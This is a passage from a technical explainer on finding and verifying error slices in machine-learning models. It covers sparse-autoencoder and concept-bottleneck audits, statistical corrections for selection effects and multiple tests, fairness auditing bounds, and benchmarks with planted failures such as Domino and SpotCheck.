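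$$\delta(k)=\sigma\bigl(\text{average activation in generated images}-\text{average activation in real images}\bigr)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 0.5 means that concept *k* is equally strong in both sets. The researchers called concepts that scored below 0.1 suppressed and those above 0.9 exaggerated. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds. All four generators failed to reproduce solid white on documents, but only Kandinsky failed on pans. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 had similar profiles (a correlation of 0.82), while version 1.5 had correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 with the other two generators.

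The concepts come from an autoencoder that Bohacek and colleagues trained on embeddings from DINOv2, an image network separate from the generators, so the audit misses whatever DINOv2 doesn't represent. They also trace some of the largest differences between individual images to vague captions rather than to errors by the generator.

Other researchers are using sparse autoencoders to study failures in models that take images and text. *FailSAE* (2026) uses 49,152 features, and *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies the technique to robot control, with 2,048 features and 500 recorded task attempts.

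### Features that predict errors but don't cause them

A feature that is active when a model makes mistakes may not cause them. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, using multiple-choice questions from eight datasets and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. Sparse autoencoder features predicted wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.7.

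Many such features reflect the format of the question. A feature might be active mainly when the correct answer is labelled A. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore scored each feature on how much it depended on the answer letter, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and surface properties of the text. They removed features in the top fifth on any of these measures, applied further filters and chose 55 of the remaining features for the main test.

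They then changed these features one at a time, by removing them, setting them to their average or strengthening them, while the model processed the question or the options. Across 41,280 trials, the changes turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. Changing these features corrected a larger share of wrong answers than changing randomly chosen features (0.189% against 0.058%), so they have some influence, but far too little to repair errors. These trials don't rule out errors that several features cause together, and larger models may behave differently.

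Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, a rival method for detecting errors, and found that 95.5% of the features it selected failed their screening for format effects. A feature fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four measures, so 59% of all features would fail if the measures were independent (1 − 0.8⁴). HalluSAE's features shifted the model's preferences between answers much more than the others did, but its correction rate was not detectably higher.

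### Limits of the concepts

CB-SLICE avoids part of this problem because a concept bottleneck model predicts the label only from its concepts. However, it requires training a different model. On water birds over land, the ordinary network was right 75.0% of the time, and the two concept bottleneck models 63.6% and 47.7%. On photos of dogs indoors, the figures were 76%, 42% and 48%. An audit of a concept bottleneck model may therefore find faults that the original network has to a lesser degree or not at all. Konforti and colleagues reply that the performance gap is shrinking and that developers can build such models on top of existing networks.

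The concept list can also be incomplete, and the concept labels can be wrong. For the digit task, the list includes the digits but not handwriting styles, so the keywords can show that the encoder misread a 3 but not which styles of 3 are hard to read. For the photos of cats and dogs, Konforti and colleagues assigned the concept labels with CLIP. The encoder learns whatever mistakes CLIP made, so CB-SLICE again depends on an outside model, which it is meant to avoid.

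Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts, but they can only return concepts that the model represents in some form, so they may miss rare groups. The results also depend on the autoencoder. When Bohacek and colleagues analysed Llama with an autoencoder built for another language model, Gemma 2, they found similar themes but not the same concepts. For example, a Llama feature for "explaining time requirements and duration" corresponded to a broader Gemma feature for "dates and numeric sequences".

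A feature's label may not match what activates it. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that several features of an aircraft classifier matched recognisable parts of planes, but others responded to more than one thing. One of the weak concepts that Bohacek and colleagues found in Llama was "image contrast adjustments", although the model can't process images. They looked at the texts behind it and found image-editing scripts, tutorials and metadata.

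Labelling a feature from its strongest examples makes such mismatches more likely. SAEfarer shows the strongest activations by default, but it computes the error rate over every story that activates the feature at all. Suppose a feature is active in 200 stories. The 20 strongest are about sports statistics, and the classifier gets them all right. The other 180 merely contain numbers, and it gets 60 of them wrong. The feature's error rate is 30%, and anyone who labels it from the strongest examples would wrongly conclude that the classifier struggles with sports statistics.

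## Checking a description on new inputs

Slice discovery methods look for groups with many errors, so the photos they return tend to make a failure look worse than it is. In the zebra example from Plumb and colleagues, an accuracy of 90% could look like 0%.

The model in the snow example is right on 95% of all photos and 70% of snow photos. Suppose a method returns 20 snow photos, and the model got 18 of them wrong. A developer who writes "the model does worse in snow" has found a real error slice. But if she estimates its size from those 20 photos, she will put accuracy in snow at 10% and the gap at 85 points, when the gap is really 25.

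A fair estimate needs snow photos that nobody picked because of the model's answers. Suppose the developer collects 50, and the model gets 36 of them right, or 72%. The usual 95% confidence interval is

$$0.72\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.72\times0.28}{50}}\approx0.72\pm0.12$$

so accuracy in snow is probably between 60% and 84%. The whole interval lies below 95%, so the model does do worse in snow, but by 11 to 35 points rather than 85. Fifty photos can't settle whether the gap exceeds a threshold such as 20 points. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 320 snow photos.

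Selection distorts the estimate even when a method returns whole groups and not just their errors. Suppose there are 100 slices of 50 photos each, and the model's true accuracy on every slice is 80%. The measured accuracies will vary by chance, and the lowest will typically be about 66%. A developer who picks that slice and measures the model's accuracy on new photos from it should expect about 80%.

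### False alarms among many candidates

The same luck also makes some ordinary slices look like error slices. Suppose a method proposes 400 candidate slices, and the model does just as well on each as it does elsewhere. A test at the 5% level flags a slice without a gap 5% of the time, so testing all 400 gives about 20 false alarms. If the method also proposed 20 true error slices and the test caught them all, about half of the flagged slices would be false alarms.

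Automatic searches can return thousands of slices. When Chen and colleagues ran HiBug2 on four models that locate people's joints in photos, using 7,057 validation images, it returned 11,357 error slices for the smallest model and 2,053 for the largest.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 400 candidates, a slice passes only if its p-value, the chance of a result at least this bad if the slice had no gap, is at most 0.000125. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%. The 50 snow photos pass easily, because a model with 95% accuracy in snow would make 14 or more errors on them only about once in ten million tries. A slice of ten photos with three errors also has 70% accuracy, but a model with 95% accuracy on such photos would make three or more errors 1.2% of the time. This slice passes the uncorrected test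 and fails the corrected one, even though the model's weakness on it may be just as real.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected false discovery rate, the share of flagged slices that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and then flags the first *k* slices. With 400 candidates and α = 10%, the 30th smallest p-value must be at most 0.0075. If that is the last one to meet its limit, the procedure flags 30 slices, of which about three at most should be false.

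Neither correction helps if the method used the model's errors to draw the boundaries of a slice. A group made up entirely of the model's mistakes has a p-value so small that it would pass any correction. *Data splitting* avoids this. The developer searches for slices in one half of the data and tests them on the other half, which had no influence on the search. She can also test only the ten most interesting candidates, and then she corrects for ten tests instead of 400. However, splitting leaves a smaller sample for testing. Half of the 2,000 photos would include about 50 snow photos, which gives the wide interval above.

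### Bounds that hold for many subgroups at once

An auditor sometimes has a fixed list of groups, such as every combination of race, sex and age band, and wants to know how the model does on each. Separate 95% intervals for 48 groups would miss the true value in two or three of them on average. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, construct bounds that hold for all the groups together. They write the disparity of a group *G* as

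$$\epsilon(G)=\mathbb E\,[L\mid G]-\theta$$

where *L* is the loss on an example (for instance, 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer) and θ is a target, usually the average loss over everyone.

The method uses a *bootstrap* to estimate how far the measured disparities might be from the true ones. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, recalculates every group's disparity, and records the largest deviation from the original figures. After several hundred repetitions, the 95th percentile of these largest deviations, *t*\*, gives a margin that covers all the groups at once.

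Small groups cause trouble because their measured disparities swing widely and would determine the maximum nearly every time. The method therefore shrinks each deviation according to the group's share of the data, *P*(*G*), before taking the maximum, and reverses the shrinking in the final bound:

$$\epsilon_{\text{lower}}(G)=\hat\epsilon(G)-t^*\,\frac{\hat s(G)}{P(G)^2}$$

Cherian and Candès make the scaling factor *ŝ* grow with *P*(*G*)<sup>3/2</sup>, so the margin for a group with 5% of the data is only about 4.5 times the margin for the whole dataset, as it would be for an ordinary interval. If *ŝ* were the same for every group, that margin would be 400 times as large, which is too wide to be useful. In their experiments, they apply this scaling to groups with at least 1% of the data. The resampling also accounts for overlap between groups, which the Bonferroni correction does not.

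The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In simulations with a 90% target, the bounds held for all groups at once in 81 to 87% of trials with 100 to 400 examples, and in 88 to 91% of trials with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès limit only the false discovery rate when finding error slices, because a false flag does less harm than falsely certifying that a model is fair. They calculate a p-value for each group with the bootstrap and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They prove that, for large samples, this keeps the rate within the limit if the target is known in advance, no group is vanishingly small, and either the groups don't overlap or each example is scored only as right or wrong. In tests on census data with a limit of 10%, the share of false flags stayed well below the limit.

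Cherian and Candès applied the procedure to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. Earlier work had shown that African-American defendants who didn't reoffend were more likely than white ones to receive a high-risk score. They checked several dozen combinations of race, sex and age for a false positive rate more than five percentage points above the average. Among African-American defendants, the procedure flagged mostly the younger ones, and it also flagged nearly every other group under 25, so a description that mentioned only race would have left out much of the pattern.

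*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) pursues the same two goals without the bootstrap, which cuts the computing time in simulations.

When the groups aren't fixed in advance, Cherian and Candès recommend data splitting, for example by fitting a decision tree to one half of the data and testing its leaves on the other. Either way, the auditor must know which examples belong to each group. This is easy when a column in a table records the attribute, as with race or age, but there is usually no column for a group like "cars in the snow".

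### Retrieving photos that match a phrase

Some descriptions can't be tested. Chen and colleagues quote an automatically generated caption, "a photo of setup by banana", and it is hard to say which photos would match it.

When the description is a clear phrase, text similarity is the easiest way to find new examples. A joint embedding such as CLIP ranks a new collection of photos by how closely they match "a car in the snow", and a person looks through the top results and discards those that don't fit. It's best to check the photos before seeing the model's answers, since someone who expects the model to fail in snow may be too willing to count a misclassified photo as snowy.

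LADDER (Ghosh and colleagues) uses a similarity score, without a person, to sort images by whether they match a description. With images sorted this way, a pneumothorax classifier was right on about 98% of collapsed lungs with a chest tube and 31% of those without one. A bird classifier was right on 97.3% of flying water birds and 68.6% of other water birds.

The ranking itself can be wrong. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models for matching images to descriptions on a benchmark of six kinds of object in six settings. SigLIP, which compares embeddings as CLIP does, reached a precision-at-10 of 0.51. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, reached 0.69, and GPT-4o reached 0.71. SigLIP took a tenth of a second per 1,000 images, not counting the time to compute the embeddings, while Qwen took ten seconds and GPT-4o five minutes.

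Checking by hand removes photos that don't fit, but it can't add the ones the ranking missed. The top results for "a car in the snow" are likely to be scenes with deep snow. If the model mostly fails on cars in grey slush, a test on the top 50 would wrongly suggest that the description is false. Drawing photos at random from everything above a cutoff is a better test, though the person will have to discard more of them.

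AdaVision, which Gao, Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023, retrieves photos in a loop with a person, who works through an interactive interface. As Chen and colleagues describe it, GPT repeatedly proposes scenarios that might be difficult for the model, and the system retrieves photos of them to check. This loop can find failures that no fixed dataset contains, but the selection effect returns because a person who keeps pursuing failures ends up with photos chosen because the model gets them wrong. A fair estimate of the gap therefore needs another fresh sample at the end.

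### Selecting matches with a language model

A keyword search of text often misses most of a group. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, give the example of finding hotel reviews that mention a hotel's location. Searching for the word "location" found 6% of them. A longer list of terms, written after reading 30% of the group, found 65%.

SemSlicer asks a language model whether each text in a dataset belongs to a group. The user supplies a phrase describing the group, such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into the question "Is the text related to muslim?" GPT-4 Turbo can improve the wording. SemSlicer then picks eight varied texts from the dataset and has one of the models label them. If nearly all eight fall outside the group, it can ask GPT-4 Turbo to write extra examples. Flan-T5, which is smaller and cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo, then uses the question and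 the examples to answer yes or no for every text.

Yang and colleagues tested nine versions of this process on 26 groups whose true members they knew. They scored each version by F1, which combines the share of selected texts that belong to the group (precision) with the share of the group that the tool selects (recall):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

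Average F1 ranged from 58% to 76%. The best version included examples and had a person edit the question. Selecting one group from 6,000 online comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for paid human labellers.

The best version scored 89% on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 comments written to test hate speech detectors, but only 59% on real online comments. One reason is that each group made up just 0.5 to 3% of the real comments. Suppose a selector finds 90% of a group's members and wrongly accepts 2% of everything else. In a set of 2,000 photos with 100 snow photos, it would pick 90 snow photos and 38 others, so 70% of its picks would be right. If there were only ten snow photos, it would pick nine of them and 40 others, and a model with 70% accuracy in snow would seem to be about 90% accurate there.

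Yang and colleagues checked how much such mistakes matter for finding error slices by scoring a model on the true members of each group and again on the texts SemSlicer selected. The model did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 groups, and SemSlicer's selections revealed all seven. They also produced one false alarm. On the HateCheck comments about gay people, the model scored 70.6%, slightly above its average of 69.4%, but 63.8% on the comments SemSlicer selected. Among the real comments, the selections understated the gap from the average for four of the five weak groups. For comments about homosexuality, for example, the model scored 82.8% on the true group and 87.8% on the selected one, against an average of 93.5%.

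The wording of the question also affects the result. When the researchers had the language model write the question five separate times, the F1 for a single group varied by up to 14 points. The tool may also apply a phrase more broadly than the user intended. For "Muslim", it selected a comment about Turkey's ruling party that never mentions religion. A user testing how a toxicity classifier treats comments about Muslims might not want that comment included.

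### Generating the test inputs

If no collection contains enough examples, a developer can create them. Plumb and colleagues list methods, including work by Wiles and colleagues, that assume a tool for making *counterfactual* images, which differ from an original in one respect. With such a tool, a developer can test the model on images of the same car on the same street with and without snow. Any change in the model's answer comes from the snow or the editing, whereas real photos with snow also tend to differ from those without it in light, season and country.

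Generated examples should belong to the group the developer asked for, but the generator may not have followed the request. For instance, a document reader tested on pictures from the generators that Bohacek and colleagues audited might fail because the paper in them isn't white. Generated examples may also be clearer than real ones. SemSlicer did much better on HateCheck than on real comments, which is consistent with this concern, although the rarity of the real groups is probably part of the reason.

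One control is to generate photos of cars without snow using the same tool. Suppose the model gets 96% of real snow-free cars right but only 86% of generated ones. Ten points of any accuracy gap between real snow-free photos and generated snow photos may then come from the image generation rather than the snow. The relevant comparison is therefore between generated cars with snow and generated cars without it. For language models, some methods also search automatically for new prompts that make the model fail.

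### Testing hypotheses on parts of an image

An object detector makes many predictions per photo. Suppose a street scene shows six cars in plain view and one half hidden behind a pedestrian, and the detector misses only the half-hidden car. A test that marks the whole photo as an error attributes that error to everything in the photo, including the six cars the detector found.

GH-ESD, the method from Zhang and colleagues, instead tests hypotheses on individual objects, treating each correctly detected object, missed object, false alarm and badly placed box as a separate unit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, reads a short description of the task and lists conditions that are likely to be difficult, such as "bicycle at night", as hypotheses. An image-reading model also describes regions of sample images, and Gemini turns recurring details into further hypotheses.

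Qwen2.5-VL-7B then looks at each unit, with its position marked by a box, and answers whether the hypothesis is true of it. Its answer is a score between 0 and 1 instead of a simple yes or no:

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

where the two *z* values are the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word. If they are 2 and 0, *c* is 0.88.

Finally, GH-ESD checks whether errors become more common as *c* rises. If half-hidden bicycles are a problem, the detector should fail more often on the units that fit that description best. The method discards units with *c* of 0.5 or less, sorts the rest by *c*, and slides a window along them, fitting a straight line to the errors as a function of *c* at each position. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. "Dumpsters that look like trucks" passed this test. "Very distant cars" failed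 because errors showed no steady trend. There were too few cars "severely occluded by trees" to decide.

Taking the steepest window is a lenient rule because it searches many windows for the strongest evidence. Zhang and colleagues give five units as an example of the smallest allowed window. Suppose such a window held scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector failed only on the last unit. The slope would be 20, a hundred times the threshold, because of one error. They also tried a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation. It did about as well (an F1 of 0.78 against 0.77), and its results held up under a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Both versions choose hypotheses by their errors on the existing images, so measuring the size of the gap still requires new images.

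To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues built GESD, a benchmark of over 12,000 images from three public collections. They ran four detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. Three researchers studied the errors and defined 21 error slices for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the models' predictions with correct answers everywhere outside the slices. Every remaining error therefore belongs to a known slice, so methods can be scored clearly, but the task is easier than a real audit, where most errors may belong to no slice anyone has defined.

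GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73 on detection, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. Of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses, 74% matched a true slice, and they covered 90% of the true slices. Of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations, 36% matched, and they covered 71%. Tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" can't express that a person is in front of the bicycle. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches, but it also generates GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it might be biased towards phrasing like its own.

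Most of the result came from the language model's own knowledge. Hypotheses from the task description alone reached 0.62, those from the image descriptions alone 0.21, and the two together 0.73. This matters for the selection effect because Gemini wrote the task-description hypotheses without seeing any of the detector's errors. HiBug2 has a similar option, in which GPT uses general knowledge to predict which tag combinations will be difficult. On those combinations, performance was 18.4% below the overall figure for bear classification, 27.2% below for joint location and 18.0% below for object detection.

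### Repair as an indirect test

A developer can also act on a description and see whether the model improves. If "cars in the snow" names a real weakness, training on more snowy cars should help more than training on the same number of random photos.

Chen and colleagues made this comparison with HiBug2. They added 500 photos to the bear classifier's training set and measured accuracy on separate test photos. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9% when the extra photos came from the worst slices and to 81.7% when they were chosen at random, so about 60% of the improvement came from having more data of any kind. Photos chosen with the older HiBug, whose tags are cruder, gave 83.2%. For object detection, the targeted images raised the average precision score from 0.651 to 0.683, while random images raised it only to 0.655, which is better evidence that the slices identified real weaknesses in the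 model.

Ghosh and colleagues use LADDER's hypotheses to retrain a classifier's final layer. For each hypothesis, they guess from the similarity scores which images show the attribute, build a set balanced between images with and without it, and train a separate final layer on that set. A new image goes to the layer whose hypothesis fits it best. They compared the results with DFR, which retrains a single final layer using true group labels. The scores are for the worst group, such as collapsed lungs without chest tubes:

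| Images | Before repair | DFR, with true group labels | LADDER, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 69.1 | 88.2 | 91.4 |
| Celebrity photos | 62.2 | 87.1 | 88.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 60.3 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Mammograms (RSNA) | 69.8 | 71.2 | 76.4 |
| Mammograms (VinDr) | 45.6 | 68.1 | 82.5 |

The improvement over the original classifiers is large, so the hypotheses must have captured much of what was wrong with them. But guessed labels are unlikely to be more accurate than true ones, so LADDER's lead over DFR probably comes in part from using several final layers instead of one.

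A successful repair is weak evidence that a slice's description is accurate. Zhang and colleagues repaired the bird classifier using slices from four methods, with ten runs each. The worst-group accuracy was 88.9% with FACTS, 89.6% with LADDER, 89.8% with Domino and 90.4% with GH-ESD, and results for a single method varied between runs by more than most of these differences. For all methods except LADDER, the repair scored each image by its similarity to the discovered slices, so it tested which images a method had grouped together, and a slice with a misleading caption could still produce a successful repair. The methods differed more on the celebrity photos, where GH-ESD reached 88.2%, Domino reached 82.7%, and FACTS reached 60.0%, no better than the classifier before repair.

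Changes in training settings can also produce an improvement that seems to confirm a hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on photos of bicycles, and its average precision rose from 27.2 to 28.6. When they gave more weight to cases where a person partly hides the bicycle, it rose to 33.6. However, the second run also used a learning rate five times higher. Without a run that changes only the weighting, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the weighting.

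Repairing one slice can damage others. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with white, sitting teddy bears, accuracy on the repaired slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. On slices that shared neither tag, it fell from 82.9% to 79.1%, which they attributed to overfitting on the new photos. The loss is smaller than the gain but applies to far more photos. If the repaired slice held 40 photos and the unrelated ones 1,000, the repair would correct 15 mistakes and add 38. Ghosh and colleagues note that methods that train for the worst group often reduce accuracy on other groups, which is one reason LADDER keeps a separate final layer for each hypothesis.

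## Benchmarks with planted failures

Testing a description on new photos shows whether the description holds, but not how many error slices the method missed. To measure that, researchers run the method on a model with planted failures and count how many it finds.

### Domino's benchmark

Earlier tests of slice discovery covered only a few cases or relied on people looking through the results. Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote a program to generate cases. Each *setting* consists of a labelled dataset, a model that does worse on some slice, and a list of that slice's true members. The program starts from a dataset whose annotations name a meaningful group, such as people in glasses, and alters the data so that a model is likely to fail on that group. It makes the group rare (1 to 10% of its class), makes an attribute correlate with the label (at 0.2 to 0.8), or mislabels 1 to 30% of the group.

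The researchers trained a model on each dataset and kept the setting only if accuracy was more than ten points lower on the slice than elsewhere. This left 1,235 settings: 984 with everyday photos or faces, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with EEG (recordings of electrical activity in the brain). They also made 1,603 settings with simulated models, whose predictions are random draws. On photos, a simulated model is right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it.

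For each true slice, the benchmark computes the precision-at-10 of the best-matching returned slice and counts the true slice as found if that precision exceeds a threshold. Domino found 36% of the slices in the 1,235 settings with trained models, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Spurious correlations account for 706 of these settings and rare groups for only 202. Rare groups were generally harder to find, so Domino would probably have found a smaller percentage in a benchmark with a larger share of them.

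Precision-at-10 also measures only the ten most typical members of a returned slice. A slice of 200 photos gets a perfect score if those ten are snowy, even if the other 190 have nothing to do with snow. A returned slice can also be too narrow. Plumb and colleagues point to examples from Domino's results in which the planted slices were people wearing glasses, people with brown hair and smiling people, but the method returned men wearing glasses, women with brown hair and smiling women. These would score well, but a developer might wrongly conclude that the model is biased by gender.

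### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

Plumb and colleagues built a benchmark called SpotCheck that scores the whole set of returned slices. A returned group *Ŝ*<sub>*k*</sub> *belongs* to a true slice *S*<sub>*m*</sub> if enough of its photos are in that slice:

$$\mathrm{precision}(\hat S_k,S_m)=\frac{|\hat S_k\cap S_m|}{|\hat S_k|}\ge\lambda_p$$

The *coverage* of a true slice is the share of its members that appear in at least one group belonging to it. The method has found the slice if the coverage is at least λ<sub>*r*</sub>. With *M* true slices and *K* returned groups, the two rates are

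$$\mathrm{DR}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\bigl[\mathrm{coverage}(S_m)\ge\lambda_r\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{FDR}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\Bigl[\max_m \mathrm{precision}(\hat S_k,S_m)<\lambda_p\Bigr]$$

Suppose a model has two planted slices, 100 snowy photos and 60 photos taken inside cars, and a method returns four groups:

| Returned group | Photos | Snowy | Inside a car |
|---|---|---|---|
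| A | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| D | 40 | 0 | 0 |

With both thresholds at 0.8, A and B belong to the snow slice and together cover 85% of it, so that slice counts as found. Only 75% of C consists of car interiors, so C belongs to neither slice, and the interiors count as missed. The discovery rate and the false discovery rate are both 50%. With both thresholds at 0.5, C belongs to the interiors slice and covers 75% of it. The discovery rate rises to 100% and the false discovery rate falls to 25%, although the groups are the same.

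The matching rule combines A and B because a user who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the model fails on zebras. Other rules for matching groups to slices are possible. Zhang and colleagues note that recall is sensitive to the rule, because returned slices may split or merge the true ones, and that earlier papers mainly report precision.

SpotCheck's false discovery rate is also lenient. It counts returned groups only as far down the ranked list as needed for the discovery rate, and it leaves out models on which the method found nothing. If the method had ranked A and B first in the example, its false discovery rate at the stricter thresholds would be 0.

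### Results on drawn shapes and on photos

SpotCheck's pictures contain coloured squares, rectangles, circles and text, and the classifier must decide whether there is a square. Five to seven features define a planted slice, for example "blue striped squares and text on a speckled background". The training labels are wrong for every picture in the slice, while the test labels are correct. Because the program chooses every feature, the researchers could check that each classifier had the planted faults and no others. They trained 100 classifiers with one to three planted slices each and let each slice discovery method return up to ten groups.

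They then repeated the test on COCO, a collection of everyday photos with labelled objects. The classifiers detected animals, vehicles or furniture. Each planted slice contained photos of either one kind of object, such as zebras, or a combination, such as elephants with people or bicycles without a backpack. Mislabelling the training photos did not always produce the intended failure, so the researchers kept only the 65 of 90 classifiers whose recall, the share of true cases they detect, was at least 20 points lower on each planted slice than elsewhere. A smaller test used bird photos from OpenImages, another collection, with one to three mislabelled species per classifier.

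| Method | Drawn shapes: discovery rate | Drawn shapes: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% | 61% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% | 56% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% | 39% |
| *Thresholds (precision, coverage)* | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3 |

Discovery rates are much lower on COCO than on the drawn shapes, even though the thresholds are looser. Plumb and colleagues warn against reading the rates on drawn shapes as estimates for realistic images. PlaneSpot's ten-point lead over Domino on COCO isn't decisive, since each figure has a standard error of about five points. On OpenImages, where covering 30% of a slice was enough, the best three methods were within five points of one another.

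### What makes slices harder to find

When a classifier had more planted slices, every method found a smaller share of them and had a higher false discovery rate. Domino's benchmark planted one slice per model, so Plumb and colleagues suspect that its results overstate how well methods work on models with several faults. Much of the difficulty comes from methods merging separate slices, as when group C in the example mixes snow with car interiors. Merging doesn't explain every miss, since 13% of the photos in the slices Spotlight missed did not appear in its results at all.

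Testing the effect of the number of planted slices took more care on real photos, because the classifiers learned narrow slices, defined by two objects, less reliably than broad ones. Narrow slices made up 54% of the learned slices in classifiers with one planted slice and 40% in those with three. Classifiers with three slices therefore had slices that were easier to find on average, which could hide the effect of having more of them. The researchers trained new classifiers with only broad slices, and discovery rates still generally fell as the number of slices rose. Domino did better than PlaneSpot with a single broad slice and worse with several, so a developer who doesn't know how many faults a model has can't use this result to choose between them.

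Slices with narrow definitions were also harder to find. On the drawn shapes, every method except Spotlight found fewer of the slices defined by seven features than of those defined by five, and on COCO all four did worse on pairs of objects than on single ones. All the methods were less likely to find a slice if its definition included whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own embedding, were less sensitive to the kind of feature in the definition than Domino and Barlow, which use an embedding from another network.

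### Tuning without the answer

Before the main test, Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 separate classifiers whose planted slices they knew. PlaneSpot came first in these tuning runs with a small weight on the classifier's confidence, but would have come third, behind Spotlight and Domino, without that weight.

With the same settings, all four methods had discovery rates five to nine points lower on the 100 new classifiers than on the 20 spare ones. Choosing the best of several settings on a small sample tends to overstate how good that setting is, just as choosing the worst slice overstates its error rate.

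Someone auditing a real model has no known slices to tune on. Plumb and colleagues could not tune the methods for individual COCO classifiers, and they think the settings they used there were probably not the best. There may be no single best setting. Spotlight found the same share of slices overall with a minimum size of 1% or 2% of the data, but the results of the two settings differed greatly depending on how narrow the slices were. Konforti and colleagues propose choosing the number of slices at which CB-SLICE's training loss stops improving. On their digit-adding task, the only dataset for which they show this, the loss and the scores against the known answer both levelled off at roughly five to ten slices.

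### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with older methods on four datasets, each with two known error slices. In Waterbirds, the slices are land birds over water and water birds over land. In CelebA, the task is to tell men from women, and one slice is blond men. In MetaShift, they are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. In MNIST-Sum, the digit-adding task, one slice is the rare pair (2, 2). The other consists of (1, 1) pairs that aren't red, because the researchers had coloured 90% of the (1, 1) pairs red. The table gives precision-at-10 for concept bottleneck models whose two parts they trained one after the other:

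| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| K-means | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With two slices and ten photos for each, Spotlight's score of 0.05 on Waterbirds means that one of the twenty photos was right. GEORGE matched CB-SLICE on MetaShift but scored far lower elsewhere. When the researchers replaced the image network inside the Waterbirds model, Domino's score fell from 0.72 to 0.51, while CB-SLICE's stayed about the same.

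The comparison favours CB-SLICE in several ways, one of which is the number of slices each method returned. CB-SLICE returned between 7 and 16 per dataset and Spotlight only two or three, and each extra slice is another chance of a good match. The number of slices can't fully explain the scores, since K-means returned 14 slices on MNIST-Sum and scored 0.05, while Domino returned only two on CelebA and scored 0.63.

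CB-SLICE also searches only the model's mistakes, whereas the older methods search all the photos. On Waterbirds, the two known slices contain about 5% of the photos but, by the reported accuracies, about 44% of the mistakes. Konforti and colleagues measure what fraction of each returned slice, not just of its top ten photos, belongs to the true slice. CB-SLICE scored 0.70 on this measure, and the older methods scored between 0.03 and 0.25. Splitting the mistakes into land birds and water birds would score about 0.59, because about 28 of the model's 31 mistakes on land birds were photos of them over water, and about 23 of its 84 mistakes on water birds were photos of them over land. The comparison did not include this baseline, although a similar one had beaten Domino on spurious correlations in Domino's own benchmark.

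CB-SLICE also needs true concept labels, and in all four datasets these include the attributes that define the known slices, such as "lake", "outdoor" or "red". In an ordinary audit, nobody can be sure that the labels include the attribute behind an unknown failure. HiBug2 received the true labels too, but it had to search both classes of bird together, which makes "land birds on water" hard to express as a combination of tags.

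Yu and colleagues ran a comparison in 2025 on 886 public settings released with Domino's benchmark. MCSD usually came first, followed by Domino, Spotlight and then PlaneSpot, the winner on SpotCheck. In all of these comparisons, the people who ran the test had also made the winning method, so their rankings of other people's methods are probably more trustworthy. Three groups with no stake in either method compared Domino with Spotlight on photos. Domino did better in the COCO test, in most of the comparison by Yu and colleagues, and on all the photo datasets in the 2026 comparison. Spotlight did better on the drawn shapes.

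Chen and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate slice discovery methods, and write, "Error slices have no ground truths." Planting failures provides a ground truth, but only for those failures.

### How planted failures differ from natural ones

Planted failures differ in how much of the model's total error they account for. If a planted slice makes up 5% of the data, the accuracies in each benchmark imply these shares:

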